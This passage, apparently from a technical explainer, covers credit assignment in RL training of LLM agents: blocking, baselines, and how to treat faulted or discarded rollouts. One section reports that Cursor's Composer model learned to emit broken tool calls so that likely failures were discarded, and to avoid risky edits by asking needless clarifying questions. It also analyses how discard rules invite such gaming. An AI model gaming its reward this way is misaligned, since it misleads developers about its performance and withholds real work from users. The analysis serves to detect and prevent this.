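| Schedules | Comparison | Variance of the advantage | Rollouts without a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, one rollout each | All eight | 0.274 | 2% |
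| Two, four rollouts each | All eight | 0.230 | 12% |
| Two, four rollouts each | Within each schedule | 0.200 | 45% |
| Four, two rollouts each | Within each schedule | 0.300 | 70% |
| One, eight rollouts | All eight | 0.171 | 24% |

Blocks of two are worse than no blocking, because the noise in a single sibling's reward outweighs the luck that the block removes. Two schedules, each shared by four rollouts, give a lower variance than eight separate schedules, but one schedule shared by all eight reduces the variance further and leaves fewer rollouts without a signal.

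Using two schedules per group adds variety. A batch of 24 groups then covers 48 schedules instead of 24, and its chance of containing a fault that occurs in 1% of schedules rises from 21% to 38%. Mirrored draws, in which the second schedule in each group is always the opposite of the first, would help further. Every group in the running example would contain one mild and one harsh block, so no batch would have an unusual share of harsh conditions. Mirroring would not change the average update with leave-one-out advantages, because each schedule on its own still has the right distribution.

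These figures describe the advantages and may not carry over to the gradient.

### What a comparison may depend on

A farmer who sorted plots into blocks by the height of the plants in July could no longer measure the effect of a fertilizer. The fertilizer made the plants grow, so comparing only plants of equal height removes much of its benefit. The rule for training is similar: **a block or baseline may use anything that the agent's action did not influence.**

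To prove it, suppose the trainer sorts finished rollouts into classes by some criterion. Let $P_k$ be the probability of class k and $\mu_k$ its mean reward. The expected reward is $J = \sum_k P_k\mu_k$, and by the product rule its gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla J = \sum_k P_k \nabla\mu_k + \sum_k \mu_k \nabla P_k$$

The first sum comes from doing better within a class, and the second from moving rollouts into better classes. If the trainer subtracts each class's mean, it removes the average of $\mu_k S$ from the update. Within a class, the average score is

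$$\mathbb{E}[S \mid k] = \frac{1}{P_k}\sum_{\tau \in k} P(\tau)\,\nabla \log P(\tau) = \frac{\nabla P_k}{P_k},$$

an identity that Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stratified GRPO*, prove as a lemma. The amount removed is therefore $\sum_k P_k\,\mu_k\,\nabla P_k/P_k = \sum_k \mu_k\nabla P_k$, which is the whole second sum.

If the policy can't influence the class, $P_k$ is constant, so its gradient is zero and comparing within classes removes nothing from the update. The same is true of any other baseline $b_k$ that depends only on the class, because the term it removes, $\sum_k b_k\nabla P_k$, is also zero. But if the policy does influence the class, comparing within classes removes all credit for reaching a better one.

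That does damage in the following example. An agent has to fetch fifty records and can request them all at once or one at a time. Requesting them all at once triggers a rate limit in half of rollouts, while requesting them one at a time runs into a fault in only 10%.

| Strategy | Meets a fault | Success after a fault | Success without a fault | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 50% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
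| One by one | 10% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.84 |

If the trainer compares faulted rollouts only with other faulted rollouts, and the rest only with each other, the two strategies look equally good. Sending everything at once has caused most of the faults but is not penalized for them. If its success rates were slightly higher within each class, at 0.32 and 0.92, training would reinforce it even though its overall success rate would be 22 points lower than the other strategy's.

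The mild and harsh schedules of the running example don't have this problem, because the environment draws them before the agent acts. In a simulator with event keys, the schedule determines which calls *would* fail, including calls that a rollout never makes. A trainer may match rollouts on the schedule, but not on which failures they encountered.

The rule also applies to single actions. A comparison for an action may use anything that happened before it, because those events are already fixed when the model samples the action.

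| Information | Can the credited action influence it? | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | No | Yes |
| The draws that decide which calls would fail | No | Yes |
| The rewards of sibling rollouts | No | Yes |
| What the agent had read before this action | No | Yes |
| Whether the rollout met a fault | Often | No |
| The number of calls in the finished rollout | Yes | No |
| The final outcome | Yes | No |

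Breaking the rule can help a developer whose deployed tools are reliable. In the earlier example of a thorough strategy with 20 calls and a hasty one with five, comparing fault-free rollouts only with each other would favor the thorough strategy by 0.8 to 0.7, because the comparison ignores the extra faults that strategy encounters. In the record-fetching example, the same calculation would hide real damage, because the agent would trigger the rate limit after deployment too. The trainer's log shows a fault in both cases and contains nothing that distinguishes them.

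### Grouping rollouts by the number of searches

Zhu and colleagues train agents that answer questions with the help of a search engine. They argue that comparing a rollout with no searches to one with several is an "apples-to-oranges" comparison. Their method, Stratified GRPO, sorts the rollouts of a prompt into *strata* by the number of searches. It then standardizes each reward with the mean and standard deviation of its own stratum. In their terms, GRPO's ordinary mean-centered advantage contains a "cross-stratum bias", which is the difference between the stratum's mean and the group's mean:

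$$R_i - \bar R = (R_i - \bar R_k) + (\bar R_k - \bar R)$$

Removing the second term reduces the variance of the advantages by exactly the variance between the strata's means. The same arithmetic applies to blocks with their own means.

But the policy chooses how often to search, so the method breaks the rule. If two-search rollouts succeed 50% of the time and one-search rollouts 30%, the difference between the strata is what should teach the agent to search twice. Zhu and colleagues' own theorem gives the average update in large strata:

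$$\mathbb{E}[A\,S] = \sum_k \frac{P_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon}\,\nabla\mu_k$$

The estimator omits the sum over $\nabla P_k$, which is the credit for choosing the number of searches. The paper calls the estimator unbiased because it matches the remaining sum of within-stratum gradients, but that sum is not the gradient of the expected reward. The paper also proves that the advantages average zero over the whole group, but this is true of any centered advantage and doesn't make the gradient correct.

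Ignoring part of the gradient can still help early in training. An agent that has not yet learned to use a second search may do worse with two searches than with one. GRPO then discourages the second search before the agent can improve at it. When rollouts are stratified by number of searches, a two-search rollout is compared only with other two-search rollouts, so the agent keeps practicing the second search. This exploration argument from Zhu and colleagues is stronger than their argument about bias.

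They trained 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and tested them on seven question-answering benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Starting model | GRPO | Strata only | Strata blended with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 33.3 | 36.7 | 41.6 |
| Instruction-tuned | 29.2 | 39.9 | 40.5 |

The largest gain, 11.3 points, was for the instruction-tuned model, but training with plain GRPO collapsed there, so part of the gain reflects training stability. The base model's 8.3-point gain is a fairer comparison. It came almost entirely from questions that require combining several facts. On Bamboogle, a benchmark of such questions, accuracy rose from 12.9% to 42.7%, while on three benchmarks of simpler questions it changed by less than one point. The base model trained with GRPO settled at about one search per question, while agents trained with Stratified GRPO settled at about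 2.5.

The last column of the table includes a safeguard. The full method takes a weighted average of the stratified advantage and the ordinary GRPO advantage:

$$A_{\text{blend}} = \alpha A_{\text{strat}} + (1-\alpha) A_{\text{GRPO}}$$

Zhu and colleagues introduced this average because a stratum with very few rollouts gives a noisy mean. Blending in this way also restores some of the missing credit for the number of searches. For the base model, it contributed 4.9 of the 8.3 points. Without it, accuracy on the three simpler benchmarks was 1.5 to 2.7 points below GRPO's, as one would expect if the agent had no direct incentive to pick the right number of searches. Noise in small strata could also explain the gap, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

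### Comparing steps that start from the same place

GiGPO, a method for agents that act over many turns, compares individual steps instead of whole rollouts. *PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains that after a group of rollouts ends, the trainer finds steps where several of them received exactly the same observation, such as the same page of a web shop. These steps share an *anchor state*. For each step, the trainer discounts the rollout's final reward by the number of steps remaining and standardizes the result among the steps with the same anchor state.

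Unlike using the number of searches, this follows the rule, because the observation came before the action. The actions that led the agent to a good page get credit at earlier steps. The one exception is when an action leads back to the same page, because the later visit joins the same comparison and the action then influences its own baseline.

A harder problem is that identical observations can come from different states. Two rollouts may show the same order page although one of them has just used up its request quota. That rollout will probably do worse whatever it does next, and a single comparison would wrongly attribute the difference to its next action. This error adds noise but doesn't bias the average update if the baseline comes only from other rollouts and the trainer doesn't divide by the group's spread. Every possible action after that history would get the same unfair penalty,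 which cancels over many samples. The noise remains because each batch contains only a few such comparisons. Fan and Liu (2026), in *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, call such advantages biased, which is too strong for the average update under these conditions.

Fan and Liu's method, ProGPO, compares steps only if their recent observations also match. This makes the comparisons fairer, but many steps have no match. In training on WebShop, a simulated shop, 33.7% of steps got no signal from other rollouts, either because no step matched or because all matching steps had the same return. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the share was 44.5%.

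To give more steps a signal, ProGPO estimates each state's value as the average return of the rollouts that passed through it, and credits an action with the change in value from one state to the next. This lowered the share of steps without a signal to 22.3% and 33.1%. The success rates below are for a 1.5-billion-parameter model with three seeds per method.

| Method | Comparison | ALFWorld | WebShop |
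|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Whole rollouts | 75.8% | 56.8% |
| GiGPO | Steps with the same observation | 85.5% | 67.6% |
| HGPO | Steps, with levels of matching history | 87.8% | 65.6% |
| ProGPO | Matching history, plus change in state value | 90.1% | 71.5% |

Most of the improvement over GRPO came with GiGPO. Matching histories more closely in HGPO helped on ALFWorld but not on WebShop.

Zheng and colleagues' PGPO also uses state values, for a different reason. In a failed rollout every step has a return of zero, so GiGPO can't distinguish a useful action from a useless one at the same anchor state if both rollouts failed later. In one of their examples, the agent has to put a heated mug in a cabinet. In one failed rollout it opens the cabinet, and in another it walks to the cabinet it is already standing at. PGPO gives more credit to opening the cabinet, because that leads to a state from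 which other rollouts succeeded.

State values should also remove some environment luck. Suppose four rollouts reach the page for confirming an order, and an outage then ruins one of them. With undiscounted returns, the page has a value of 0.75, and the action that led there gets the same credit in all four rollouts, including the ruined one. State values don't remove luck in the step itself. If a call to a working tool happens to return an error page, the agent lands in a state with a lower value and the call is penalized. Fan and Liu list this among the limitations of their method.

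Neither study injected tool faults, which would interfere with exact matching in two ways. An error message changes the observation, so a faulted rollout often has no match. A stale read looks like a normal observation, so exact matching compares rollouts that are in different states.

### Comparing within versions of one image

In *ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the trainer controls the blocks. The paper trains visual agents that zoom into very large photographs. Lin, Liu and colleagues noticed that agents often guess from common sense. For example, an agent may answer that a woman holding up a small device has a smartphone, without inspecting that part of the image. To expose such guesses, they build sets of up to three versions of a photograph that differ only in one small object, in this case a smartphone, a calculator or a TV remote, so that each version has a different correct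 answer.

With three versions and four rollouts of each, the trainer can compare all twelve rollouts or only the four from the same version. If the agent always answers "smartphone", pooled GRPO, which compares all twelve, gives each correct guess an advantage of +1.41 and each wrong one −0.71. Comparing only within a version makes every advantage zero, because all four rollouts have the same reward.

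The version is independent of anything the agent does, so the rule allows both comparisons. With mean-centered advantages, their average updates point in the same direction and differ only in length. Comparing within versions removes the differences between versions, but leaves each rollout with three siblings for comparison instead of eleven. The results are mixed, which fits this trade-off. The table shows the percentage of image sets for which the agent answered all versions correctly. All agents started from the same 9-billion-parameter model. The columns give the resolution limit for each view in megapixels (MP).

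| Method | Comparison | 0.5 MP | 2 MP | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Within versions | 44.0 | 53.4 | 59.3 |
| GRPO | Pooled | 38.0 | 51.6 | 52.6 |
| RLOO | Within versions | 31.3 | 50.0 | 58.7 |
| RLOO | Pooled | 37.2 | 52.2 | 61.0 |

At all five resolutions tested, separate comparisons did better with GRPO, while pooled comparisons did better with RLOO. In a similar experiment with text passages, RLOO agents answered all three passages correctly in 81.0% of sets when compared within versions and 80.2% when pooled, a difference well within the variation between training runs. So these results don't show that finer blocks are better in general.

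Lin and colleagues' own method, CrossRPO, multiplies the within-version RLOO advantage by a weight that grows with the success rate on the other versions. The weight comes from other rollouts, so it satisfies the rule, but by design it changes the objective to also reward solving the whole set. CrossRPO reached 63.3% at maximum resolution, versus 58.7% without the weight and 57.3% when the weight came from unrelated images.

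### Baselines that know the schedule

Blocking estimates the expected reward under a schedule by running several rollouts under it. A trainer could also learn a function that predicts this reward from the schedule. *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) calls this an *input-dependent baseline*. Its main example is a program that assigns incoming jobs to one of two servers. If a burst of large jobs arrives just after a decision, the queues grow and the decision looks bad, even if it was sensible. An ordinary baseline depends only on the current queues, so it doesn't account for the burst.

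The input-dependent baseline b(s, ω) takes both the current state s and the whole sequence of future arrivals ω. The policy can't use the future arrivals, because they haven't happened yet when it acts, but the trainer computes the update after the episode and has a record of them. Given the state, the arrivals don't depend on the action a, so the baseline's contribution to the average update is

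$$\sum_{s,\omega} \rho(s,\omega)\, b(s,\omega) \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0,$$

where ρ(s, ω) measures how often each combination occurs. The inner sum is the average score, which is always zero. The proof fails if actions affect the arrivals, for example if customers who wait too long stop sending jobs.

Mao and colleagues also derive the baseline that minimizes the gradient's variance. It averages the expected return over the possible actions and weights each by the squared length of its score:

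$$b^*(s,\omega) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_a\big[\lVert\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\rVert^2\, Q(s,a,\omega)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_a\big[\lVert\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\rVert^2\big]}$$

Q(s, a, ω) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, given arrivals ω. The baseline used in practice is the plain average of Q over actions, which is easier to learn.

This function is difficult to learn from long input sequences, and a recurrent network that read the whole sequence did not significantly improve on an ordinary baseline. Repeating each sequence in several rollouts did work. The trainer starts with a general value network, adapts it to one sequence using half of that sequence's rollouts, and uses the adapted network as the baseline for the other half. It then repeats the process with the halves swapped, so no rollout influences its own baseline. Paired rollouts with leave-one-out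 advantages are a simpler version of this method that replaces the network with the average reward of the sibling rollouts.

In the two-server example, the input-dependent baseline reduced the gradient's variance 50-fold and raised the test reward by 33%. In a larger version of that task and a video-streaming task, it raised the reward by 25–33%. On three simulated robots that faced random wind, floating tiles or a moving target, it improved the reward by between 25% and a factor of three. All tests used input sequences absent from training. Random arrivals cause most of the variation in the server task's rewards, so a tool-using agent with a luck share of 0.375 has much less to gain.

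In the running example, a perfect baseline of this kind would be 0.9 for mild schedules and 0.3 for harsh ones. A success then gets an advantage of +0.1 under mild conditions and +0.7 under harsh ones. The variance of the advantages falls from 0.24 with a perfect ordinary baseline to 0.15, which is lower than for any arrangement in the table of eight rollouts. Each rollout can keep its own schedule, so a batch still covers 192 schedules. Because the baseline isn't computed from sibling rollouts, a group whose rewards are all equal still provides a signal.

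An inaccurate baseline of this type makes updates less precise but doesn't bias their average, as long as the rule holds. The idea is largely untested for language-model agents. On the live web, where the trainer doesn't control the schedule, a separate monitor could check each service at fixed times and record outages for the baseline to use. That record would satisfy the rule unless the agents' own requests caused the outages.

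### Learning from what happened afterwards

There is often no clean record of the environment's randomness, but the rest of the rollout contains clues about it. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Alice, who plays soccer badly with strangers but wins because her teammate Megan is excellent. With a baseline based only on what Alice knew before the game, her mistakes would get credit for the victory. The baseline may also include Megan's skill, because the game revealed it and Alice's play did not cause it.

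Their *future-conditional* baseline uses a summary Φ of the rollout, which can include later events. If Φ is independent of the action given the state before it, the average update is correct and the variance of the advantage can't be higher than with an ordinary baseline. If Φ does contain information about the action, they multiply the baseline by a correction,

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{P(a \mid s, \Phi)}\; V(s,\Phi),$$

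where V(s, Φ) is the expected return given the state and the summary, and P(a | s, Φ) is the probability of the action in hindsight. When one averages over actions, P cancels, and V multiplies a sum of scores that is zero:

$$\sum_a P(a\mid s,\Phi)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{P(a\mid s,\Phi)}\,V(s,\Phi)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = V(s,\Phi)\sum_a \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = 0$$

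The correction fixes the problem in the record-fetching example. Let Φ be whether the rollout met a fault, and suppose the policy picks each strategy half the time. Five sixths of the faulted rollouts sent everything at once, so the baseline of 0.3 becomes 0.3 × 0.5/0.833 = 0.18 for those rollouts and 0.90 for the faulted one-by-one rollouts. Without a fault, the baseline of 0.9 becomes 1.26 for all-at-once rollouts and 0.70 for one-by-one rollouts. The average advantage is then −0.12 for the all-at-once strategy and +0.12 for the one-by-one strategy, and this gap of 0.24 equals the difference between their success rates.

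However, the method adds noise to single rollouts. For example, an all-at-once rollout that meets no fault and succeeds now gets 1 − 1.26 = −0.26. The method also fails if Φ rules out an action completely, because P is then zero.

Mesnard and colleagues mainly use a version without the correction. A neural network extracts Φ from the rollout, and training encourages Φ to help predict the return without helping a second network guess which action the agent took. They tested this on a task in which the agent has to match a number between −10 and 10, and the reward contains random noise. After acting, the agent receives feedback that depends on the number, its action and the noise. An ordinary policy gradient did much worse as the noise grew, while the new method was largely unaffected.

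Weakening the penalty on Φ for revealing the action sharply reduced performance. The baseline could then predict the reward so well that hardly any advantage remained, as if every outcome were luck. The paper compares this to "learned helplessness". Even with the full penalty, the method did slightly worse than the ordinary method when there was almost no noise, because Φ still contained some information about the action.

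They also tested an agent that had to pick up a key in one room, collect apples in a second and open a door in a third. In one version, all the apples in an episode were worth either 1 or 10 points each, chosen at random, and opening the door was worth only 1. An ordinary actor-critic agent needed around three billion steps before it opened the door 80% of the time, while the new method learned to open it quickly. When apples were always worth 1 point, both methods solved the task.

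Language-model training has also started to use hindsight. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* lists "hindsight-augmented value estimation" and an asymmetric actor-critic design among the features of its PPO training. In such designs, the critic (the network that predicts rewards) typically has information that the policy lacks. Under the rule, the critic could safely use a record of disks that filled up regardless of the agent's commands, but not the final outcome.

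If the only reward comes at the end, a critic given the outcome can predict the reward exactly, which makes every advantage zero. A baseline that depends only partly on the outcome can be harmless. If it moves a fixed fraction c of the way from the expected reward to the actual one, all advantages are multiplied by 1 − c and keep their proportions. Mean-centering does this with c = 1/8 in a group of eight.

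A leak does more harm when it depends on the agent's behavior. Suppose some coding rollouts run the tests before finishing, so the record shows whether the code passed. A critic that reads the record predicts their rewards almost perfectly, which leaves their advantages near zero, while rollouts that skip the tests keep advantages of normal size. As a result, the agent gets no credit for testing, even if testing raises its success rate.

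Li and colleagues simulate what else could have happened instead of using summaries of the future. Their method reruns an observed trajectory with some actions replaced by new samples from the same policy. The rerun reuses the recorded result as long as it is in the same state and takes the same action as the original, and it draws new randomness once the two differ. The difference between the original return and the rerun's return shows what the replaced actions contributed, and the Shapley value, a formula from game theory, divides the total among the actions.

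The rerun with all new actions corresponds to the baseline. Li and colleagues show that its return contains no information about which action the agent originally took in a state, because the new actions are independent samples. The average update therefore stays correct.

They tested the method on their decision problem with a skill branch and a luck branch, extended to 100 steps and run with 50 seeds. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, their method succeeded more often than all the other methods, including Mesnard and colleagues'. Without the noise, several of the other methods did as well or better.

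Each rerun takes as much simulation as the original episode. On the skill-and-luck problem, one rerun per episode doubled the simulation per episode, but the method needed at most a quarter as many episodes. On a second task, with 16 reruns per episode, it needed fewer episodes than the alternatives but no less simulation in total. All of these environments have small tables of states that a simulator can restore exactly. A tool-using agent rarely returns to exactly the same state after it has written something different, so a rerun would soon draw new randomness. Event keys could keep the faults matched for longer, but nobody appears to have combined them with reruns.

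## Repairing, retrying and discarding failed rollouts

Blocks and baselines improve the comparison between rewards but do not correct the rewards themselves. When a sandbox crashes halfway through a rollout, there may be no meaningful reward to compare. The developer can fix the sandbox, and the trainer can rerun the rollout, discard it, or record a zero, which penalizes the policy for the crash.

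### Repairing the sandbox

Problems in training the previous model, KAT-Coder-V2, led to the audit in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*. Early runs often crashed, and even more often the reward rose only slowly. The team first blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort tuning its settings and trying new variants. They then monitored more samples more closely and found that many of the failures came from the sandbox.

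| Fault | Repair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container images fill the disks, and slow sandboxes time out | Delete images early if the next steps are unlikely to need them | 6–7% of rollouts invalid | Under 1% |
| Sandbox setup overwrites settings that graders read | Correct the bug in the framework | 6–7% of samples misgraded | Under 1% |
| All sandbox faults together | | About 16% | Under 2% |

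Disk use at peak times had been about 95%, so the machines were deleting old data almost constantly. After the repair, disk use settled at about 60%, and training collapses became roughly ten times less frequent. Between these two stages of development, the team also changed the rewards and the range of agent software used in training, so the repairs may not account for the whole improvement.

A group-relative trainer would also have gained a lot from these repairs. If faults hit rollouts independently, a 16% fault rate affects at least one rollout in 75% of groups of eight, while a 2% rate does so in 15% of groups.

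### Telling a fault from a failure

Some faults always remain, so the trainer needs a rule for which failures to excuse. *Recursive AI-Led Development of Frontier Industrial Coding Model* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes one for iCoder-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model that writes chip designs and GPU programs. The AI agent that ran most of the model's development worked out the rule after finding that broken test tools were producing false grades.

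The rule uses a closed list of infrastructure errors, such as dropped requests and GPU failures. Any other failure counts against the model. After a listed failure, the system retries a limited number of times. If there is still no verdict, the rollout gets a reward of −1, which lies outside the normal range of 0 to 1 and marks the reward as missing. The trainer leaves these rollouts out of the group's mean, its standard deviation and the loss. If fewer than two valid rollouts remain, the group contributes nothing.

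Other ways of handling a missing verdict distort the advantages of the remaining rollouts. Suppose a group of eight has three successes, three failures and two rollouts without a verdict. With standardized advantages, the options compare as follows.

| Treatment of the two missing verdicts | Each success | Each failure | Each missing verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | +0.91 | −0.91 | 0 |
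| Fill in the group's mean | +1.08 | −1.08 | 0 |
| Score them as 0 | +1.21 | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| Treat the −1 as a real reward | +1.05 | −0.15 | −1.35 |

Filling in the mean for the broken rollouts shrinks the standard deviation, which inflates the other rollouts' advantages. Treating the −1 as a real reward is worst, because the two broken rollouts then receive nearly all the negative advantage and the real failures receive almost none.

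Yang and colleagues also try to stop the model from excusing its own failures. Only a trusted control channel can report a listed error, so the model's output cannot trigger such a report directly. A pass also requires an explicit success message. The grader previously treated the absence of a failure message as success, which rewarded test runs that stopped before finishing their checks. Yang and colleagues count simulation timeouts as infrastructure failures, but a generated circuit whose simulation never finishes could also cause a timeout, so the control channel would have to distinguish a slow server from an endless simulation.

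*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang et al., 2026) trains coding agents inside existing *harnesses*, the programs that prompt a model and carry out its tool calls. If a repository fails to build, the system reports a setup failure instead of a zero reward. The trainer leaves out rollouts that ended in setup failures or ran out of time. These made up 7.1% of rollouts with Claude Code, 6.4% with OpenCode and 2.4% with OpenHands SDK. They were mostly timeouts with Claude Code and mostly setup failures with OpenCode, although all three harnesses used the same sandbox system.

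Scoring lost rollouts as zeros can distort validation results. Du and colleagues evaluated the same starting checkpoint four times under different computing loads. The success rates spanned 2.4 percentage points when they scored every lost rollout as a zero, but 0.8 points when they counted only the tasks that had run.

*ClawGym II* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule for agents that do office and computer tasks. When a sandbox fails to start or returns a connection error, the trainer drops the rollout from both the group's baseline and the update. If the trainer dropped it only from the update, its false zero would still lower the baseline and make every sibling look better than it was.

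### How a model learned to break its own tool calls

Discarding can also let the policy avoid negative rewards by producing rollouts that will be thrown out. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a case at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on how real users respond to its work. The trainer originally discarded examples with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

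A discarded rollout has an advantage of zero, while an ordinary failure has a negative one. Suppose the baseline is 0.6 for every task. On a task that the model solves 10% of the time, an honest attempt has an average advantage of 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, which is 0.5 lower than the advantage of a broken call that gets the rollout discarded.

A group-relative trainer partly avoids this because its baseline on that task would also be 0.1, so honest attempts would average zero advantage, the same as broken calls. But the incentive returns when the agent can tell partway through that a rollout is going worse than the others in its group. In the running example, an agent that meets harsh conditions succeeds 30% of the time, while the group average is 60%.

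| What the agent does under harsh conditions | Average advantage |
|---|---|
| Keeps working | −0.3 |
| Breaks a call, and the trainer discards the rollout | 0 |
| Breaks a call, and the trainer scores a failure | −0.6 |

If the agent learns to break a call in every harsh rollout, only the mild rollouts remain. The recorded success rate then rises from 60% to 90%, but the true rate falls to 45% because the agent no longer solves any tasks under harsh conditions. The incentive to break calls also grows as the baseline rises. Once the baseline reaches 0.9, an honest attempt under harsh conditions has an average advantage of −0.6.

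For the general case, let K be 1 if the trainer keeps a rollout and 0 if it discards it. Write $P_K$ for the probability of keeping a rollout and $\mu_K$ for the average reward of those it keeps. In large groups with mean-centered advantages, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[K(R-\mu_K)S\big] = \nabla(P_K\,\mu_K) - \mu_K\nabla P_K = P_K\,\nabla\mu_K.$$

Training therefore raises the success rate *among the rollouts that the trainer keeps*. A policy can raise this rate by solving more tasks or by getting its likely failures discarded, and the update reinforces both.

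Composer also learned to avoid penalties without having a rollout discarded. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write, and it began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Such questions are appropriate when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking them. Jackson and colleagues say that the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply without intervention. They noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward. They also argue that such exploits are easier to catch with real users than in a simulator, where a model that cheats just gets a higher score.

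### When discarding is safe

Discarding is safe if the agent can't influence which rollouts the trainer discards, as when a machine loses power for reasons unrelated to its workload. $P_K$ is then a constant, and $\mu_K$ is the success rate in an environment without the fault. The update points in the right direction for that environment, and the policy gains nothing from trying to cause faults.

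The trainer must also discard faulted rollouts regardless of how they ended. It may be tempting to keep the ones that succeeded anyway, since their rewards are clearly earned. Suppose the trainer keeps all mild rollouts but only the successful harsh ones. With success rates m under mild and h under harsh conditions, the average reward of the kept rollouts is

$$\mu_K = \frac{m+h}{1+h}.$$

At m = 0.9 and h = 0.3, raising the success rate by one point under mild conditions increases $\mu_K$ 13 times as much as raising it by one point under harsh conditions. The trainer has therefore almost stopped rewarding the agent for succeeding under harsh conditions, even though it keeps those successes.

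When a fault depends partly on the agent, as many do, the effect of discarding depends on which rollouts the fault removes. In the example of the thorough and hasty strategies, discarding every faulted rollout favors thoroughness, just as comparing only fault-free rollouts did. This works because, within each strategy, good and bad rollouts are equally likely to be hit by a fault, whereas Composer's broken calls mostly removed rollouts that would have failed.

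Clock limits are more like the Composer case, because an agent that is stuck may use up more time. Du and colleagues leave out rollouts that run out of clock time but keep the verdicts of those that reach the turn or token limit. A failing agent would therefore get a better advantage by running a slow command until time runs out than by using up its turns. The paper doesn't describe an agent learning to do this, and success on SWE-bench Verified rose by 5.8 to 9.4 points under the three harnesses. Scoring timeouts as failures would remove this incentive, but it would also penalize the agent for slow machines. Limiting the time spent on the agent's own commands, excluding delays in the sandbox service, would better separate delays the agent causes from those it doesn't.

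*ClawGym II* has a rule with the same weakness. One of its harnesses, OpenClaw, prompts the model to retry after a malformed tool call, and each retry adds a branch to the record of the rollout. The trainer discards rollouts with too many branches because they have typically got stuck in repeated or failed generation. Song and colleagues accept losing a little data to keep corrupted signals out of the update. But the model itself produces the malformed calls, so a policy could learn to make enough of them to get a rollout discarded and avoid a bad reward.

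The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* instead penalizes calls with missing or wrong parameters, whether or not the task succeeds, which is similar to Cursor's fix. This works because the model alone chooses the parameters, whereas penalizing every call that returned an error would also punish the model for outages.

A developer can check for this problem in the logs. If faults have nothing to do with the agent, the share of discarded rollouts should stay roughly constant as the policy changes, and it should be no higher on tasks the agent usually fails than on other tasks. A rise during training may only mean that the machines are overloaded, but it is a reason to read the discarded rollouts. As a related safeguard, iCoder's training halts when too many rollouts lack a verdict.

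### When retrying is safe

Retrying a failed rollout keeps the group at full size but gives the policy the same incentives as discarding does. If the trainer reruns each rollout until it finishes without a fault, the average update is $\nabla\mu_K$, the same as with discarding apart from the factor $P_K$. A policy that can trigger the fault could make a broken call to get a fresh attempt under new conditions. Retrying whole rollouts is therefore safe under the same condition as discarding them.

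Retrying only the grading is safer because the agent's work stays the same, but the reason for the retry still matters. iCoder's system retries when an infrastructure error has prevented a verdict, so correct and incorrect answers get the same treatment. A trainer that regrades every rejected answer gives wrong answers a second chance to pass.

With the earlier error rates, $\delta_{FN}$ for false rejections and $\delta_{FP}$ for false acceptances, the strength of the learning signal is proportional to $1-\delta_{FN}-\delta_{FP}$. If the trainer regrades each rejection once and the grader's errors are independent, it becomes

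$$(1-\delta_{FP})^2 - \delta_{FN}^2 = (1-\delta_{FN}-\delta_{FP})(1+\delta_{FN}-\delta_{FP}).$$

Regrading rejections therefore helps only if false rejections are more common than false acceptances. With 10% false rejections and 2% false acceptances, the strength rises from 0.88 to 0.95. With the two rates swapped, it falls from 0.88 to 0.81. Regrading also doesn't correct errors that the grader repeats every time.

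### Training only on the winners

Some training methods keep only the rollouts that did well and train the model to imitate them. A group-relative trainer can't do this with pass-or-fail rewards, because the successes all get the same reward, which leaves no differences to learn from. Supervised training has no baseline, so it can learn from successes alone, including those that were due to luck.

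Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, analyzed this problem in Decision Transformers. These models learn from recorded episodes to predict the next action given the current state and the return the episode achieved. To use such a model, one asks for a high return and carries out the actions it predicts. In the paper's example, a safe action always pays 1. One of the gambles pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. If the recorded data contain both equally often, a third of the episodes that returned 1 come from the gamble. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, for an average of

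$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5) + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 \approx -0.17.$$

More data doesn't help, because the selection has removed the episodes in which the gamble lost.

Paster and colleagues prove that such a model can reliably reach a goal only if selecting episodes by that goal leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. Selecting by return fails this test because the gamble always wins in the selected episodes. A target for imitation must not depend on the environment's luck, much as a baseline must not depend on the agent's action.

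Their remedy, ESPER, sorts episodes into clusters trained to indicate which actions the agent took but not the results of the environment's random draws. It then replaces each episode's return with the average for its cluster, so a lucky gamble gets the same low value as an unlucky one. The table shows average scores over three seeds, where 1.0 is the best possible.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL, which learns values | ESPER |
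|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 (number puzzle) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Luck does less damage when rewards are only 0 or 1 and the rollouts come from the current policy. The average score of the successful rollouts is then

$$\mathbb{E}[S \mid R=1] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R\,S]}{J} = \frac{\nabla J}{J},$$

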